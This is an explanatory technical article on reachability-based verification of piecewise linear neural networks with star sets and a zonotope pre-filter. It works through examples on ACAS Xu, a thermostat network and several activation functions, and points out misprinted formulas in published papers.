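# Verifying piecewise linear neural networks with star sets and a zonotope pre-filter

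## Representing a network's possible outputs with star sets

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network never gives a forbidden output for any input within some range. Testing cannot prove this because a range of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs, and only some of them can be tried. Reachability analysis passes the whole range through the network at once and examines the resulting set of outputs. This requires a way to store sets of points that stays manageable through hundreds of successive operations, such as star sets.

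Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Piecewise Deep Neural Networks*, describe a star-set method for networks with piecewise linear activation functions. Hoang-Dung Tran wrote the paper, published in *Formal Aspects of Computing* in August 2021, with Stanley Bak, Taylor T. Johnson, Diego Manzanas Lopez, Patrick Musau, Luan Viet Nguyen, Neelanjana Pal, Weiming Xiang and Xiaodong Yang. They wanted formal guarantees about networks before anyone relies on them in safety-critical systems. Tran, Lopez and colleagues had published the star algorithms in 2019 in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, and all seven of them also worked on the 2021 paper. The 2021 paper added a zonotope pre-filter, a quick test that lets the program skip many slower calculations.

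### The verification problem

A feed-forward network passes a vector of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix W of weights, adds a vector b of biases, and then applies an activation function to every entry of the result separately. Each entry belongs to one neuron. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a vector is an affine map, which is easy to reason about, so the difficulty lies in the activation function. A very common one is ReLU, the rectified linear unit:

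ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, and as long as each neuron stays on one piece, the network is a single affine map.

Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, define the verification problem for a network, a set I of inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs, where linear inequalities describe both sets. The reachable set is everything the network can output from I. The network is safe on I exactly when the reachable set and U have no point in common. If they overlap, one would also like a counterexample, an input in I whose output lies in U. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance, and researchers compare tools on shared benchmarks.

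The most important benchmark here is ACAS Xu, a flight-tested system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid mid-air collisions. Its designers compressed their 2 GB lookup table to 3 MB by training 45 small networks to imitate it. The networks need checking because the imitation is inexact. Each network has 5 inputs that describe the situation of the aircraft, 5 outputs that score the possible advisories, and 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, or 300 neurons in total. One standard property requires the network to advise a turn when two aircraft approach each other head-on. The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score in this situation.

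### Stars and their two cheap operations

A star is a set of points of the form

x = c + Vα, where Cα ≤ d

The vector c is the centre and α is a list of free parameters. The inequalities Cα ≤ d form the predicate, which limits the values α can take, and the matrix V maps each allowed α to a point c + Vα. Any bounded convex polyhedron (a bounded set with flat sides and no dents) is a star, because c can be zero, V can be the identity matrix, and the predicate can be the set's own inequalities. When the predicate is a box, meaning each parameter has its own interval, the star is a zonotope. Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, so a triangle is a star but not a zonotope. According to *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (Link, 2025), researchers first used stars to simulate linear systems and later adapted them to neural networks.

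Stars suit neural networks because two operations on them are nearly free. The first is the affine map. Applying W and b to a point of the star gives

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α

which is a star with a new centre and a new V. The predicate does not change at all. The second operation cuts a star with a half-space, the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality hᵀx ≤ g. Substituting c + Vα for x and moving the constant to the right gives

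(hᵀV)α ≤ g − hᵀc

This is one more inequality on α, so the cut adds one row to C and one entry to d, and leaves c and V unchanged.

Link works through both operations on the square in which each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. The weight matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the bias is (1, −1). The square's centre is the origin and its V is the identity, so the mapped star has centre (1, −1) and its V is the weight matrix. The first coordinate of a point in the mapped star is therefore 1 + 2α₁ + α₂. To keep only the points where that coordinate is at least zero, the program adds −2α₁ − α₂ ≤ 1 to the predicate.

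The obvious alternative is to store a polytope as its list of half-spaces, {x : Ax ≤ d}. Cutting is just as easy in this form, but the affine map becomes hard. If W has an inverse, one can substitute it into the inequalities, but in a network W often has none, because layers differ in size and ReLU sets coordinates to zero. The general method is to list the polytope's corners, map each one, and recompute the inequalities from the new corners. A box in 50 dimensions has 100 inequalities and about 10¹⁵ corners. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, identify the affine map as the most computationally demanding step of the earlier polyhedron-based method, which star sets replaced.

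### Exact analysis of one ReLU layer

The 2019 algorithm takes a star through a layer in three steps.

1. It applies the layer's weights and biases to the star, as above.
2. It finds the lowest and highest value, l and u, that each neuron can take on the star.
3. It goes through the neurons one at a time. If l ≥ 0, ReLU changes nothing and the star stays as it is. If u ≤ 0, ReLU outputs zero throughout, so the algorithm sets that neuron's entry in c and its row in V to zero. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is a crossing neuron, and the algorithm splits the star into the part where the neuron is at least zero, which it leaves alone, and the part where the neuron is negative, in which it sets the entry and the row to zero.

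The zeroing applies to a row of V, because each row corresponds to a neuron and each column to a parameter. *Star Set Reachability*, a documentation page for VeriVITAL's verification tool NNV, has "column" here instead, but zeroing a column would erase a parameter from every neuron in the layer.

Tran and colleagues illustrate the split with the same square and no weights. The centre is (0, 0), V is the identity, and the predicate consists of α₁ ≤ 1, α₂ ≤ 1, −α₁ ≤ 1 and −α₂ ≤ 1. The first neuron ranges from −1 to 1, so its range crosses zero. Adding −α₁ ≤ 0 to the predicate gives the right half of the square. Adding α₁ ≤ 0 instead gives the left half, which collapses onto the vertical segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1) when the first row of V is set to zero.

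That segment is also the left edge of the right-hand half, so it adds no new points. Its star still matters because the predicate restricts α₁ to between −1 and 0, which records which inputs ended up on the segment. The second neuron ranges from −1 to 1 on both pieces, so splitting each again gives four stars: a unit square, two segments and the single point (0, 0).

Two neurons gave four stars, and N neurons can give 2^N, because each output star corresponds to one choice of sign for every neuron. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, the bound is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Actual counts are far lower, and Tran and colleagues obtained 421 stars for one ACAS Xu network and one set of inputs. One reason is that many neurons keep the same sign over the whole input set and never split it. Another is that the input has only five dimensions. The 50 neurons of the first layer can cut a five-dimensional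 set into at most about 2.4 million pieces, far fewer than 2⁵⁰, which is about 10¹⁵. The description of each star also stays fairly small, because a split adds a row to the predicate but no parameters. An ACAS Xu star has five parameters from the first layer to the last.

### Reading the violating inputs off the output stars

To check safety, the program intersects each output star with the unsafe set and checks whether the result is empty. A star is empty exactly when no α satisfies its predicate. If all the intersections are empty, the network is safe; otherwise it is unsafe. Exact analysis always gives one of these two answers if it finishes.

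Star sets can also identify every input that leads to an unsafe output. Affine maps and splits change c and V and add rows to the predicate, but the parameters α keep the same meaning through every layer. So if an output star's intersection with the unsafe region has a non-empty predicate, the program can combine that predicate with the centre and V of the original input set to get the inputs that lead to that part of the region. The union of these inputs over all output stars is the complete set of counterexamples. In the case with 421 stars, Tran and colleagues defined as unsafe any output with a "clear of conflict" score of at least 15.8 and a "strong right" score of at most 15.09. Sixty of the stars reached that region, so the violating inputs were the union of 60 stars in the input space. Tran and colleagues point out that random simulation quickly finds a single counterexample, so the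 advantage of star sets here is that they find all of them. They suggest using the complete set to generate training examples that make the network more robust.

Reluplex, the 2017 solver that star-set papers use as their speed benchmark, expresses the network and the property together as one logical formula containing arithmetic. It then searches for values that satisfy the formula, an approach known as satisfiability modulo theories, using a version of the simplex method adapted to ReLU. Each property requires a separate run, whereas a single reachable set can be used to check every property that concerns the same inputs.

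### One star in place of many

When exact analysis produces too many stars, the 2019 paper offers an over-approximate version that never splits. At a crossing neuron with input x and bounds l and u, it introduces a new parameter y to stand for the neuron's output, and requires only that

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of y against x, these three lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU graph forms two of its sides. Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025) note in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* that no convex relaxation is tighter for a single neuron considered alone. Relaxations that treat several neurons jointly can be tighter, but they often need exponentially many constraints. DeepPoly, a competing method, keeps only one of the two lower bounds on y to limit its growth,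 so it encloses a larger region.

We turn the inequalities into rows of the predicate by substituting cᵢ + Vᵢα for the neuron's input x, where Vᵢ is row i of V, and collecting the terms in α on the left.

| Inequality | New row of C, acting on (α, y) | New entry of d |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 | (0, …, 0, −1) | 0 |
| y ≥ x | (Vᵢ, −1) | −cᵢ |
| y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) | (−u/(u − l) · Vᵢ, 1) | u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l) |

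The older rows of C get a zero in the new column. The program then sets entry i of c and row i of V to zero. Finally, it adds a column to V with a 1 in position i, so the neuron's value is now y.

The pseudocode for this step in the 2019 paper has a misprint. It gives the last entry of d as ul(1 − cᵢ)/(u − l), which does not follow from the inequality printed beside it. Link's version of the algorithm has the correct value. For the first neuron of the square, where cᵢ = 0, l = −1 and u = 1, the correct entry is ½, but the misprinted formula gives −½. The resulting constraint is y ≤ x/2 − ½, which no x between −1 and 1 satisfies together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. The star would be empty, and because an empty star intersects no unsafe set, the program would report any network as safe.

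With the correct row, the square's over-approximate star covers the right-hand half of the square, which happens to be the exact output set. But the star loses the link between input and output. For the input x = 0, the constraints allow any y from 0 to ½, although the true output is 0, and these impossible combinations carry through to later layers. Over-approximate analysis can therefore prove safety but not a violation. The final star contains the true reachable set, so if the star misses the unsafe set, the reachable set does too. If the star touches the unsafe set, the overlap may come entirely from combinations that the network never produces, so the answer is "unknown".

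### What each bound costs

Both versions depend on l and u. The lowest value of neuron i is cᵢ plus the minimum of Vᵢα over all α with Cα ≤ d, and the highest is cᵢ plus the maximum. Finding each of these is a linear program (LP), the problem of minimising or maximising a linear expression under linear constraints. Solvers handle a single LP well, but each star that enters an ACAS Xu layer requires 100 of them, two per neuron, and in exact analysis hundreds of stars may enter. The 2019 algorithm computes the bounds once, when a star enters a layer, and reuses them for all the pieces that it splits off there. This saves LPs, but a piece may no longer cross zero at a later neuron, and splitting it anyway produces an empty star. The version that Bak and colleagues describe determines the sign again for every piece at every neuron.

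The LPs also grow with depth. In exact analysis, each split adds a constraint. In over-approximate analysis, each neuron whose input range crosses zero adds one parameter and three constraints, so an ACAS Xu network that starts from a box of inputs could end with 305 parameters and 910 constraints if every neuron crossed. Tran and colleagues observed that this growth made solving times rise from layer to layer. Much of the computation also goes into neurons that never cross zero, for which a rough bound would have been enough. The zonotope pre-filter of 2021 was designed to avoid those LPs.

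## Using a zonotope to decide which neurons need splitting

In exact analysis, the program needs a neuron's bounds only to check whether its range crosses zero, and a rough range is often enough to do this without solving an LP. For example, if a neuron's value must lie between 0.5 and 3.5, its exact range cannot cross zero. The pre-filter gets rough ranges from an outer zonotope, which contains the star and which the program propagates through the network alongside it.

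Stanley Bak, Hoang-Dung Tran, Kerianne Hobbs and Taylor T. Johnson described this pre-filter in 2020 as one of several optimisations for nnenum, Bak's verification tool written in Python. Bak, Tran and Johnson then worked on the 2021 paper, which adds an outer zonotope to each star in the Matlab tool NNV. Some later work, such as Link's, credits the idea to the 2021 paper alone.

### The procedure

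Suppose the input set is a box. A star can describe it with one parameter per input, each running from −1 to 1, and that star is already a zonotope, so the program starts with two identical sets. If the input set is not a box, the program uses LPs to find the smallest box around it and starts the zonotope from there. It then updates the two sets together:

- It applies every affine map to both sets.
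- When it sets a neuron to zero, it does so in both sets.
- When it splits the star, it adds the new constraint to the star and leaves the zonotope alone.

The zonotope does not include the constraint because cutting a zonotope usually produces a shape that is not a zonotope. For example, cutting a square along its diagonal leaves a triangle. Skipping the cut makes the zonotope larger than necessary, but it still contains the whole star set.

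At neuron i, a point of the zonotope has the value cᵢ + Vᵢ₁α₁ + Vᵢ₂α₂ + …, and each parameter can take any value from −1 to 1 regardless of the others. The value is highest when every αⱼ has the same sign as Vᵢⱼ, and lowest when every αⱼ has the opposite sign. The bounds are therefore

l = cᵢ − Σⱼ |Vᵢⱼ| and u = cᵢ + Σⱼ |Vᵢⱼ|

On ACAS Xu this sum has only five terms, no matter how many constraints the star has collected, whereas an LP has to include all of them. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the bounds determine what ReLU does to the neuron, and the program solves no LP. If l < 0 < u, the neuron might be a crossing neuron, so the program solves LPs over the star to check.

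### Why the result does not change

The filter is safe as long as the zonotope contains the star. This is true at the start because the zonotope is either equal to the input set or a box around it. Applying the same affine map to both sets preserves the containment, and setting a neuron to zero is an affine map. A split makes the star smaller and leaves the zonotope unchanged, so the zonotope still contains the star.

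The zonotope's range for a neuron therefore contains the star's range. If the zonotope's range lies entirely on one side of zero, so does the star's, and the program can skip the LPs because they would lead to the same decision. Otherwise, the program solves them. In exact analysis, the filter reduces the number of LPs solved without changing the reachable set.

### A worked layer

Consider a layer of three neurons and a star with two parameters, α₁ and α₂, each between −1 and 1. After the layer's affine map, the neurons have these values:

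x₁ = α₁ + 0.5α₂ + 0.5

x₂ = α₁ − 0.5α₂ + 2

x₃ = α₁ + 0.25α₂ − 0.5

The zonotope gives 0.5 ± 1.5 for x₁, which is the range [−1, 2]. It gives [0.5, 3.5] for x₂ and [−1.75, 0.75] for x₃.

The program takes the neurons in order. The zonotope's range for x₁ contains zero, so the program solves two LPs, finds that x₁ does cross zero, and splits the star into a branch with x₁ ≥ 0 and one with x₁ ≤ 0. These LPs only confirm the zonotope's range, because nothing has cut the star yet and the two sets are still equal. The range of x₂ is positive on the zonotope, and therefore on both branches, so x₂ needs no LP.

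For x₃ the zonotope still gives [−1.75, 0.75] in both branches, so the program solves two LPs in each. In the branch x₁ ≥ 0 the exact range is [−1.25, 0.75], so the program splits the star again. In the branch x₁ ≤ 0 the exact range is [−1.75, −0.75], so the program sets x₃ to zero without splitting. This leaves three stars. The one from the branch x₁ ≤ 0 is a line segment, since x₁ and x₃ are both zero and x₂ runs from 0.5 to 2.5.

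This took 6 LPs. Without the filter it would have taken 10: two for x₁, then two for x₂ and two for x₃ in each of the two branches.

Two of the 6 were avoidable. In the branch x₁ ≤ 0, α₁ can be at most 0, because α₁ ≤ −0.5 − 0.5α₂ and α₂ is at least −1. The zonotope does not include this constraint, so it still allows α₁ = 1, which gives an upper bound of 0.75 on x₃.

### Shrinking a zonotope that has grown loose

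This looseness gets worse with every split. Exact analysis divides the input set into regions, one for each output star. On one ACAS Xu instance, Bak and colleagues counted 484,555 paths through the network, each leading to one output star, so the average star comes from about one part in 485,000 of the input box. Its zonotope, however, is still computed from the whole box. When a zonotope is this loose, its ranges nearly always contain zero and the program has to solve the LPs anyway. Bak and colleagues saw this on the slowest ACAS Xu instances.

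To fix this, they shrink the zonotope after each split, which they call contraction. The star and its zonotope go through the same affine maps, so they share the centre c and the matrix V, which the program needs to store only once. The two sets differ only in which α they allow. The star requires Cα ≤ d, while the zonotope allows any α in a box. Contraction makes this box smaller while keeping every α that satisfies Cα ≤ d inside it. The box's intervals then no longer run from −1 to 1, so the program finds a neuron's highest value by setting each parameter to whichever end of its interval makes the value larger.

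The simpler of the two methods uses only the constraint that the split has just added, and needs no LP. This constraint has the form f₁α₁ + f₂α₂ + … ≤ g, where each αⱼ ranges from sⱼ to tⱼ.

1. Find m, the smallest value that the left-hand side takes on the box. It occurs at the corner where αⱼ = sⱼ if fⱼ is positive and αⱼ = tⱼ if fⱼ is negative.
2. If m > g, no point of the box satisfies the constraint, so the branch is empty and the program can drop it.
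3. Otherwise, each parameter can move at most (g − m)/|fⱼ| away from that corner before the constraint fails. If this is less than the width of the interval, shorten the interval to match. If fⱼ is zero, leave the interval as it is.

In the branch x₁ ≤ 0 of the example, the constraint is α₁ + 0.5α₂ ≤ −0.5. The smallest value of the left-hand side is −1.5, at the corner (−1, −1), so g − m = 1. So α₁ can rise by 1, from −1 to 0, and α₂ can rise by 2, from −1 to 1, which is its whole interval. With α₁ now in [−1, 0], the highest value of x₃ on the zonotope is 0 + 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. This means x₃ is negative throughout this branch and needs no LPs, which reduces the total from 6 LPs to 4. In the other branch the box does not shrink, and x₃ still needs its two LPs.

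The second method uses LPs to find the smallest box around the star's whole predicate. This takes two LPs per parameter, or 10 for each ACAS Xu star, but it finds tighter bounds that follow only from several constraints together. Suppose α₁ and α₂ each range from −1 to 1, and two splits add the constraints α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 and α₂ ≤ α₁. Neither constraint alone shortens either interval, but together they imply α₂ ≤ 0. The simpler method was still faster overall on ACAS Xu. Bak and colleagues expect both methods to slow down when the input has more dimensions, especially the LP method.

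Another way to tighten the filter is to bound the parameters with a shape that fits more closely than a box. *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification* (Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024) studies two kinds of set that are more general than zonotopes but less general than stars. Besides an interval for each parameter, a hexatope allows constraints on the difference of two parameters, αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ g. An octatope also allows constraints on their sum, so its constraints have the form ±αᵢ ± αⱼ ≤ g. Maximising a linear expression over either set reduces to a minimum-cost flow problem, which means finding the cheapest way to send goods through a network of routes with limited capacity. Specialised algorithms for this problem can be much faster than general LP solvers.

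Most splits do not produce constraints in these restricted forms, so a hexatope or octatope usually has to over-approximate the cut, as a zonotope does. In the branch x₁ ≤ 0, the coefficients 1 and 0.5 rule out an exact cut, but the tightest octatope can add the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0. The upper bound on x₃ is then −0.5, compared with −0.25 for the contracted zonotope and −0.75 for the star. A hexatope is no tighter than the zonotope in this case. The 2024 paper calls the results on several ACAS Xu networks promising, and notes that software for minimum-cost flow is less advanced than software for LPs.

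### One LP instead of two

When the zonotope leaves a neuron unsettled, nnenum usually needs to compute only one of the neuron's two bounds on the star, because it stores with each star a sample point known to belong to it. If the neuron is positive at that point, its highest value must also be positive, so nnenum solves only the LP for the lowest value. If the result is negative, the neuron crosses zero; otherwise it is never negative. If the neuron is negative at the sample point, nnenum solves only the LP for the highest value. It needs both LPs only when the sample value is exactly zero.

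Updating the sample point takes little computation, because the program only applies the same affine maps and zeroes the same coordinates as it does for the star. When the star splits, the existing sample point belongs to one of the two branches. Solving the LP that revealed the crossing also produced a point where the neuron has the opposite sign, and that point becomes the sample for the other branch.

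In the worked layer, the centre of the box can be the first sample point. x₁ is 0.5 there, so the program solves only the LP for the lowest value of x₁, which is −1 at α = (−1, −1). The branch x₁ ≥ 0 keeps the centre as its sample, and the branch x₁ ≤ 0 uses (−1, −1). No sample value in this layer is zero, so every decision that took two LPs now takes one. The total number of LPs falls from 6 to 3 with the plain filter and from 4 to 2 with contraction.

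### When to compute the bounds

So far the program has computed each neuron's bounds only when it reached that neuron. Tran and colleagues (2019) instead bounded the whole layer once, before any split. In the example, this takes 6 LPs without the filter and 4 with it. But the stored range of x₃, [−1.75, 0.75], contains 0, so the program splits on x₃ in both branches and creates an empty fourth star, with x₁ ≤ 0 and x₃ ≥ 0.

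Carrying an empty star through later layers wastes work, but the answer stays correct because the star adds nothing to the reachable set. According to VeriVITAL's documentation, NNV now uses LPs to find and remove empty branches early. Contraction can sometimes do this without an LP. For example, the highest value of x₃ on the contracted box for x₁ ≤ 0 is −0.25, so the second step of the method above shows that the fourth star is empty.

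Bak and colleagues also tried a compromise, which they call eager bounding. The program bounds every neuron in the layer at the start, and after each split it recomputes the bounds of the remaining neurons that might still cross zero. It can skip the others because a neuron that cannot cross zero on a star cannot cross zero on any part of it. Eager bounding saves work when LPs show before the first split that a neuron cannot cross zero, because the program would otherwise have to check that neuron separately in each branch. It wastes work when a neuron does cross zero at first, because the program bounds it for the whole star and then again for each branch.

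The table gives the number of LPs for the worked layer, at two per unsettled neuron. It leaves out any LPs used to detect empty stars.

| When the program computes bounds | No filter | Zonotope | Zonotope with contraction | Stars created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron at a time | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Whole layer once | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4, one of them empty |
| Whole layer, then again after each split | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

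Eager bounding does poorly in this example because the zonotope is already enough to decide whether x₂ needs splitting, so eager bounding only adds work on x₃. On ACAS Xu, however, it made nnenum slightly faster, so the final version of nnenum in the 2020 paper combines it with the zonotope, the sample point and the simpler contraction. The abstract of the 2021 paper mentions only the outer zonotope and the quick estimate of a neuron's bounds.

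### Over-approximate analysis

In over-approximate analysis, the bounds also determine the triangle that encloses a crossing neuron's output, so the size of the result depends on their exact values. If the true range is [−1, 1] and the program uses [−2, 2] instead, the triangle has four times the area. The zonotope can still identify neurons that do not cross zero, but for a crossing neuron the program must solve both LPs to get the same triangle as before, and it cannot use the sample point to skip either one.

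The zonotope must also cover the new parameter that each crossing neuron adds to the star. The interval from 0 to u is a valid choice, but it ignores how the neuron's output depends on its input, so the zonotope becomes looser from layer to layer. This is one reason to use zonotopes as a filter rather than a replacement for stars. The tool paper *NNV* (2020) describes analysis with zonotopes alone as very fast but very conservative, and usually more efficient only for very small input sets.

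NNV users can accept some of that looseness in exchange for speed. VeriVITAL documents a relaxFactor setting that ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, NNV uses LPs to compute tight bounds at every neuron. At 1, it relies entirely on estimated bounds, and in between it solves LPs for a fraction of the neurons. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) lists these relaxed methods among the options in the tool's latest version.

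Unlike the pre-filter, relaxation can enlarge the final set. As *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) explains, the relaxed star contains the ordinary over-approximate star, which contains the exact reachable set. A proof of safety is therefore valid at any relaxation setting, but a higher setting may result in "unknown" where a lower one would give a proof.

### Rounding errors

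The argument that the filter is safe depends on exact arithmetic, but LP solvers normally work with rounded numbers. Suppose the highest value of a neuron on some star is really 10⁻¹⁰, but the solver returns −10⁻¹⁰. The program then sets the neuron to zero, even on the thin slice of inputs where it is positive. The output error is probably tiny, but the computed set may no longer contain every possible output, and a proof that relies on a very small margin could be wrong.

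A solver with outward rounding would avoid this, because it always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Bak and colleagues did not account for rounding errors, mostly because they had no fast LP solver that rounded outward. They point out that Reluplex, NNV and other tools also use numerical LP solving. Rounding the zonotope's short sums outward would be easier, but it would not prevent errors on neurons that LPs decide, and c and V already contain rounding errors from the affine maps. In the 2020 experiments, nnenum gave the same verdicts as the tools NNV, Marabou and Neurify. This makes large errors unlikely, though it is weak evidence about very close cases.

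The network itself also runs in rounded arithmetic, so a proof about the ideal network may not hold exactly for the deployed program. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this makes it harder to compare tools. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and the judges might have to accept both answers. In the 2026 competition, NNV came fifth and nnenum eleventh out of 13 tools.

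Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output satisfies it only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the judges do not use the result to penalise tools that answered "safe". Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the judges also run the network in rounded arithmetic, and the software they use can change how a very close case is classified.

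## Handling leaky ReLU and saturating activation functions

ReLU changes slope only at zero, so up to now the program has only had to check whether a neuron's range crosses zero. Other piecewise linear functions can change slope elsewhere or at several points. The star method still works because each piece is a straight line, so the program can apply that piece to a star as an affine map.

### One affine map for each piece

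Suppose an activation function has k pieces and equals mₚx + sₚ on piece p. At neuron i, the program cuts the star at every breakpoint (a point where two pieces meet) inside the neuron's range. In the part on piece p, it multiplies entry i of c and row i of V by mₚ, then adds sₚ to entry i of c. For ReLU, m is 0 below zero and 1 above it, and s is always 0. One neuron can split a star into up to k stars, and a layer of N neurons can split it into up to k^N.

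The number of LPs at a neuron does not grow with the number of pieces, because the neuron's exact minimum and maximum show which pieces it touches. The pre-filter now compares the zonotope's bounds with every breakpoint. If both bounds fall on the same piece, the program applies that piece's map and solves no LP. Otherwise, it can still discard any piece outside the zonotope's range. With breakpoints at 0 and 1, for example, a zonotope range of [−1.75, 0.75] rules out the piece above 1, so the LPs are needed only to determine which of the other two the neuron touches.

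Over-approximate analysis again adds a parameter y for the neuron's output and keeps a single star. Antal and colleagues give a rule for finding the tightest constraints on y for any piecewise linear function. The program takes the endpoints of every straight segment of the graph between l and u and computes their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. Each side of the hull becomes a constraint, giving at most 2k constraints.

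The 2021 paper presents its method for piecewise linear activation functions in general. The 2020 tool paper *NNV* lists exact analysis for only two of them, ReLU and the saturating linear function (satlin in Matlab).

### Leaky ReLU

Leaky ReLU equals x when x ≥ 0 and γx when x < 0, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Link explains that leaky ReLU addresses the "dead neuron" problem, in which training stops adjusting a ReLU neuron's weights because its output is zero.

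The program splits the star at zero, as it does for ReLU, but in the negative part it multiplies the neuron's entry in c and row in V by γ instead of setting them to zero. The breakpoint is the same, so the pre-filter needs no change. In over-approximate analysis, the constraints for a crossing neuron are

y ≥ γx, y ≥ x and y ≤ ((u − γl)x − (1 − γ)ul)/(u − l)

For a neuron with bounds [−1, 2] and γ = 0.1, the constraints become y ≥ 0.1x, y ≥ x and y ≤ 0.7x + 0.6. The region is a triangle with corners at (−1, −0.1), (0, 0) and (2, 2). Its area is 0.9, compared with 1 for ReLU on the same range. The area is proportional to 1 − γ, so it shrinks as γ approaches 1 and the function gets closer to a straight line.

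### Saturating functions

The saturating linear function is 0 below 0, x between 0 and 1, and 1 above 1. A neuron with bounds [−1, 2] touches all three pieces, so exact analysis produces three stars:

- Where x ≤ 0, the program sets the neuron's entry in c and row in V to zero.
- Where 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, it changes neither.
- Where x ≥ 1, it sets the row to zero and the entry to 1.

The constraints for over-approximate analysis depend on which breakpoints the range contains.

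| Bounds of the neuron | Stars in exact analysis | Constraints in over-approximate analysis |
|---|---|---|
| l < 0 and 0 < u ≤ 1 | 2 | y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) |
| 0 ≤ l < 1 and u > 1 | 2 | y ≤ 1, y ≤ x, y ≥ l + (1 − l)(x − l)/(u − l) |
| l < 0 and u > 1 | 3 | y ≥ 0, y ≤ 1, y ≥ x/u, y ≤ (x − l)/(1 − l) |

The first row is the ReLU triangle because the neuron never reaches the upper breakpoint. For the bounds [−1, 2], the last row gives y ≥ 0, y ≤ 1, y ≥ x/2 and y ≤ (x + 1)/2, which form a parallelogram with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1).

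A neuron that doesn't split the star under ReLU may split it under a saturating function. In the worked layer of the previous section, x₂ has bounds [0.5, 3.5], so ReLU passes it through unchanged. The saturating function has a breakpoint at 1, inside that range, and cuts the star in two. Over-approximate analysis avoids the split by constraining the output y with y ≤ 1, y ≤ x₂ and y ≥ (2x₂ + 5)/12.

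This also makes the pre-filter less useful. With the saturating function, the worked layer produces seven stars instead of three. If the program computes bounds one neuron at a time, it solves 18 LPs with or without the plain zonotope, because the zonotope saved LPs only at x₂ under ReLU, and x₂ is now a crossing neuron. Contraction still reduces the total to 10. For example, in the branch x₁ ≥ 1 it shortens the interval of α₁ to [0, 1], which shows that x₂ is at least 1.5 there.

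The symmetric saturating linear function has breakpoints at −1 and 1 and outputs −1 for inputs below −1. If a neuron's input ranges over [−1, 2], it crosses only the upper breakpoint, so exact analysis produces two stars. The tightest convex relaxation is the triangle defined by y ≤ 1, y ≤ x and y ≥ (2x − 1)/3.

### Extending the method to every piecewise linear function

Researchers at RWTH Aachen University worked out these steps in full. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, cover four functions:

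- leaky ReLU;
- hard tanh, which is the saturating function with adjustable limits, so it includes both versions above;
- hard sigmoid, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between two adjustable breakpoints;
- the unit step, which jumps from one constant to another.

Antal and colleagues remark that earlier algorithms already included some of these functions, but that "no complete formalizations were available". For leaky ReLU on bounded inputs, their steps are the same as NNV's. In 2025 they extended the theory to all piecewise linear functions, but implemented only the exact version of the general rule. They tested it by treating each ReLU in the ACAS Xu networks as a general piecewise linear function. On all 90 combinations of network and property, it gave the same verdicts and numbers of stars as their dedicated ReLU code, though the dedicated code was notably faster in some cases.

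Some of the published hard sigmoid formulas are wrong. The upper bound on y should pass through (u, f(u)), where f is the activation function, but the 2023 paper uses (u, u), which is correct for hard tanh. For a hard sigmoid that rises from 0 at −3 to 1 at 3, and a neuron with bounds [−4, −1], the upper bound should reach 1/3 at x = −1, but the printed formula gives −1. Together with y ≥ 0, this removes every point except those with x = −4, so the program could report an unsafe network as safe. The 2025 paper corrects the formula for bounded ranges, but still gives y ≤ u instead of y ≤ f(u) for some ranges with no lower bound.

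One of their case studies is a neural network thermostat that should keep a room between 17 and 23 °C. Its inputs are the temperature and whether the heater is on. The network has two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons, and a unit step at the output gives either 15 (heat) or 0 (do not heat).

The first property requires an output of 0 when the heater is on and the temperature is between 22 and 23 °C. Exact analysis took 32 milliseconds, produced four stars and showed that the network violates the property. The researchers then ran the network on an input from the set of counterexamples and got an output of 15. Over-approximate analysis took 21 milliseconds but could not determine whether the property holds.

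The second property requires an output of 15 when the heater is off and the temperature is at most 17 °C, with no lower limit. Exact analysis proved this in 77 milliseconds and produced 14 stars, while over-approximate analysis, which uses a single star, proved it in 111 milliseconds. Using one star is therefore not always faster, but the network is too small to show how either method scales.

### Inputs without a limit

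The second thermostat property needs stars that extend to infinity. Exact analysis needs no change, because it cuts at the same breakpoints and applies the same maps. Over-approximate analysis needs new constraints, because a triangle cannot enclose an infinite range. If a ReLU neuron has a lower bound l < 0 but no upper bound, the tightest constraints are y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ x − l. These form an infinite strip in which y has no upper limit, whereas a saturating function keeps y between 0 and 1 however large x becomes.

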